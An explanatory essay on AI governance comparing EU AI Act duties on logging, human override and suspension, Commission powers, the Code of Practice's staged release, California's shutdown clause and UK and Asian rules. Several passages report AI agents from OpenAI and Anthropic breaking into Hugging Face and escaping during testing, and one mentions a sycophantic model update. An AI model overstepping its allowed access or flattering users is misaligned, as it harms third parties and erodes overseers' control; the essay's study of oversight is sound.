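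Under Article 26, deployers must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. They must promptly inform the developer or distributor and the regulator. They do not need to prove the danger or diagnose its cause first. A developer with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

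Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people who supervise it can understand its limits, overrule or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that stopped a hospital's system but left half the patients without an appointment would not meet the safe-state requirement.

Article 14 also requires that the design enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is weak because people can know about the bias and still miss errors. A company might try to satisfy it with one training slide, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch. Article 26 helps a little by requiring deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A regulator could read "support" to include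 enough time for each case.

For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each reviewer independently caught half of the false matches, together they would catch three-quarters. But both reviewers see the same suggestion, so their mistakes will probably overlap and the gain will be smaller.

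### Duties in force and duties postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amended timetable follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on certain uses of AI |
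| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Logs, oversight and suspension for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |

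The compliance deadline was postponed by 16 months for the first group of high-risk systems and by a year for the second, so Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 did not yet bind anyone in early December 2026.

Even in 2028 the rules will not cover every high-risk system. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply to it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 would have a reason to leave the design alone, or to describe each new model inside it as a minor change.

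### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers that come with the strongest capabilities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, lists the powers the Commission has been able to use since 2 August. The Commission can demand information, request access to a model for testing, require safeguards and fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers only if the discussions are not enough.

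The procedure is much clearer than the one behind the US order of June. A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, and the developer has procedural rights. The Commission can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. However, Article 93 requires only that restricting or withdrawing a model be "necessary and appropriate". It sets no end date for a restriction. It also doesn't guarantee quick action, so it may be of little use in an emergency.

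The AI Office also needs staff to use these powers. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit alone, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### Staged release in the Code of Practice

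The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet the duties in the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have done so.

Signatories to the safety chapter published by the European Commission (2025) promise to use appropriate safeguards. Staged access is the fourth of eight examples the chapter lists, and could mean admitting only vetted API users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or holding back the weights at first. Because staging is only an example, a developer could release a model to everyone on the first day and still comply, provided its other safeguards were adequate.

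Other commitments come closer to requiring a gate. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable by their own criteria. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

Before release, the developer must also send the AI Office a report that includes the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For Fable 5, one such condition might be the discovery of a universal jailbreak. In effect, the developer writes the rule for demotion in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic did not go that far in their public announcements. The public would benefit from seeing at least a summary of these conditions.

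Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. Suggested triggers include growth in the number of users and the amount of computing used in training. A developer that chose only the training trigger could expand a release from 1% of users to all of them without a new test.

The chapter makes a good argument for keeping records early, which is that information about the causes of an incident is often scattered and may already be lost or overwritten by the time the developer learns of the incident. Signatories therefore accept that they need to track relevant information before an incident occurs. But logging inputs and outputs, like staged release, is only an example. It is one of eleven ways to monitor a model after release.

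### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the Commission's powers concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the similar incidents at Anthropic. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to remarks by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient.

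On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still assessing them on 6 December. Nobody has yet found that either company broke the Act.

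The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument has some force, since a test in which a model breaks into another company has effects outside the laboratory. But the exemption would protect very little if every accident during research ended it. If the exemption applies, developers will largely decide how a model is controlled before its release.

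### California's shutdown clause

California nearly required an emergency override for the largest models. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build a way to shut it down promptly and completely, including any training in progress, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

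Supporters of the shutdown clause argued that a company should not build a system it can't stop, and that the cost would be small compared with the $100 million spent on training. Critics feared that the clause would end open release, because a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators responded by limiting the clause to models and copies under the developer's control. This answered the objection, but the clause would then have done nothing about a dangerous model once its weights were public.

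Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size rather than by whether they were used in risky settings, so it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. This is a fair criticism of the threshold but a weaker argument against the shutdown clause, which could have applied to risky uses as well.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law contains no shutdown duty. Its supporters see public promises as enforceable by the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A sceptic could reply that developers write their own frameworks and can therefore promise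 little.

### A British model with all three controls

CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), written for the British public sector, contains the most complete set of operational controls. A named person must be able to pause, disable, override or roll back any AI component in a live service. Services go from a pilot through two test phases to full operation, and each gate between stages has its own questions and evidence. Teams keep a log of these decisions and rehearse rollbacks.

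A new version of the model in a high-risk service, such as one that sorts benefit claims, goes to 5% of users, then 25%, then everyone, with a kill switch ready. These steps are sensibly small, but the plan doesn't specify how long each one lasts. By the earlier formula, 30 days without a failure at 5% would give an upper bound of about one failure every two days at 25%, while one day without a failure would give an upper bound of about 15 a day.

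The document also bans silent updates. If an outside supplier changes its model, a high-risk service must pause until staff have tested the new version. A benefits office using GPT-4o would have had to pause its service when OpenAI released the sycophantic update, provided OpenAI had told it about the change. The most critical services must also pause if their accuracy falls below 95%, a threshold that still allows 100 errors a day in a service making 2,000 daily decisions.

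CDDO calls its basic commitments mandatory but cites no law that requires them. A department that ignored them might fail an internal review, but a citizen could not easily rely on them in court.

### More law on records and stopping than on staging

Rules elsewhere are mostly less specific. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI and documentation of the company's safety measures. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to stop generating illegal content when they find it, to restrict or suspend users who break the law, and to keep records of such cases. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents is voluntary and recommends a gradual rollout, monitoring and points at which a person must approve an action.

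Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that doesn't behave as its operators intended, and for making clear who is responsible for doing so. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes keeping event logs at least while a system is in use. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been writing more detailed standards that companies will use to show they comply with the AI Act.

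| Text | Staging | Logging | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Absent | Binding, from December 2027 | Binding, from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Absent | Absent | Binding, if the Commission acts |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as an example | Voluntary, as an example | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Absent | Binding, for safety documents | Binding, as human supervision |
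| China's 2023 measures | Absent | Binding, for illegal use | Binding, for illegal content and use |
| UK public-sector model | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Several of the binding texts in the table require records or a way to stop the system, but none requires staged release. This is probably because the AI Act is modelled on product safety law, in which a lift or a toy is either on the market or not. An inspector can ask for a log or press a stop button, but the right pace of release depends on the product, the size of each step and how quickly faults become visible.

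Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. Lawmakers could extend this modestly by requiring such tests each time a company greatly expands access to a system. Companies would set their own thresholds, so regulators would not have to decide how fast access should expand. The extra tests would add work for small companies, so the requirement would make most sense for systems whose mistakes are hard to reverse.

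### Paperwork or safety

Critics of the AI Act say it mainly produces paperwork. A company could keep its logs for six months without reading them, name a supervisor who approves everything, and file a long report without making its model any safer. The summer's incidents lend this criticism some support. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in "from a corporate blog", as The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had been subject to the rules for general-purpose models for almost a year by then, though the Commission could not yet enforce them.

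Defenders of the rules reply that documents give regulators something to enforce. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt measurably safer practices. If a developer has reported to the AI Office which conditions would undermine its case for release, and those conditions occur, officials can ask why the model is still available. Without that report, they would have to build the case against keeping it available from scratch.

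Regulators can now also request access to companies' models, and companies that refuse face fines. Earlier in 2026, regulators depended on companies to volunteer that access, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out. The EU's cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web calls this a much more concrete answer to the criticism that the rules are just paperwork, but adds that nobody has explained what would happen if the tests revealed a serious problem.

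The AI Act's instruction to "remain aware" of automation bias is close to pure paperwork, because no inspector can check it. A stop control, however, is easy to check. A regulator could arrive unannounced at a company with a high-risk hiring tool, ask the duty manager to stop it, and time how long that takes. It could then pick ten rejected applicants from the company's correspondence and ask for the matching log entries. The Act does not require such drills, but they would take an afternoon and would show which companies have working controls rather than just good documents.
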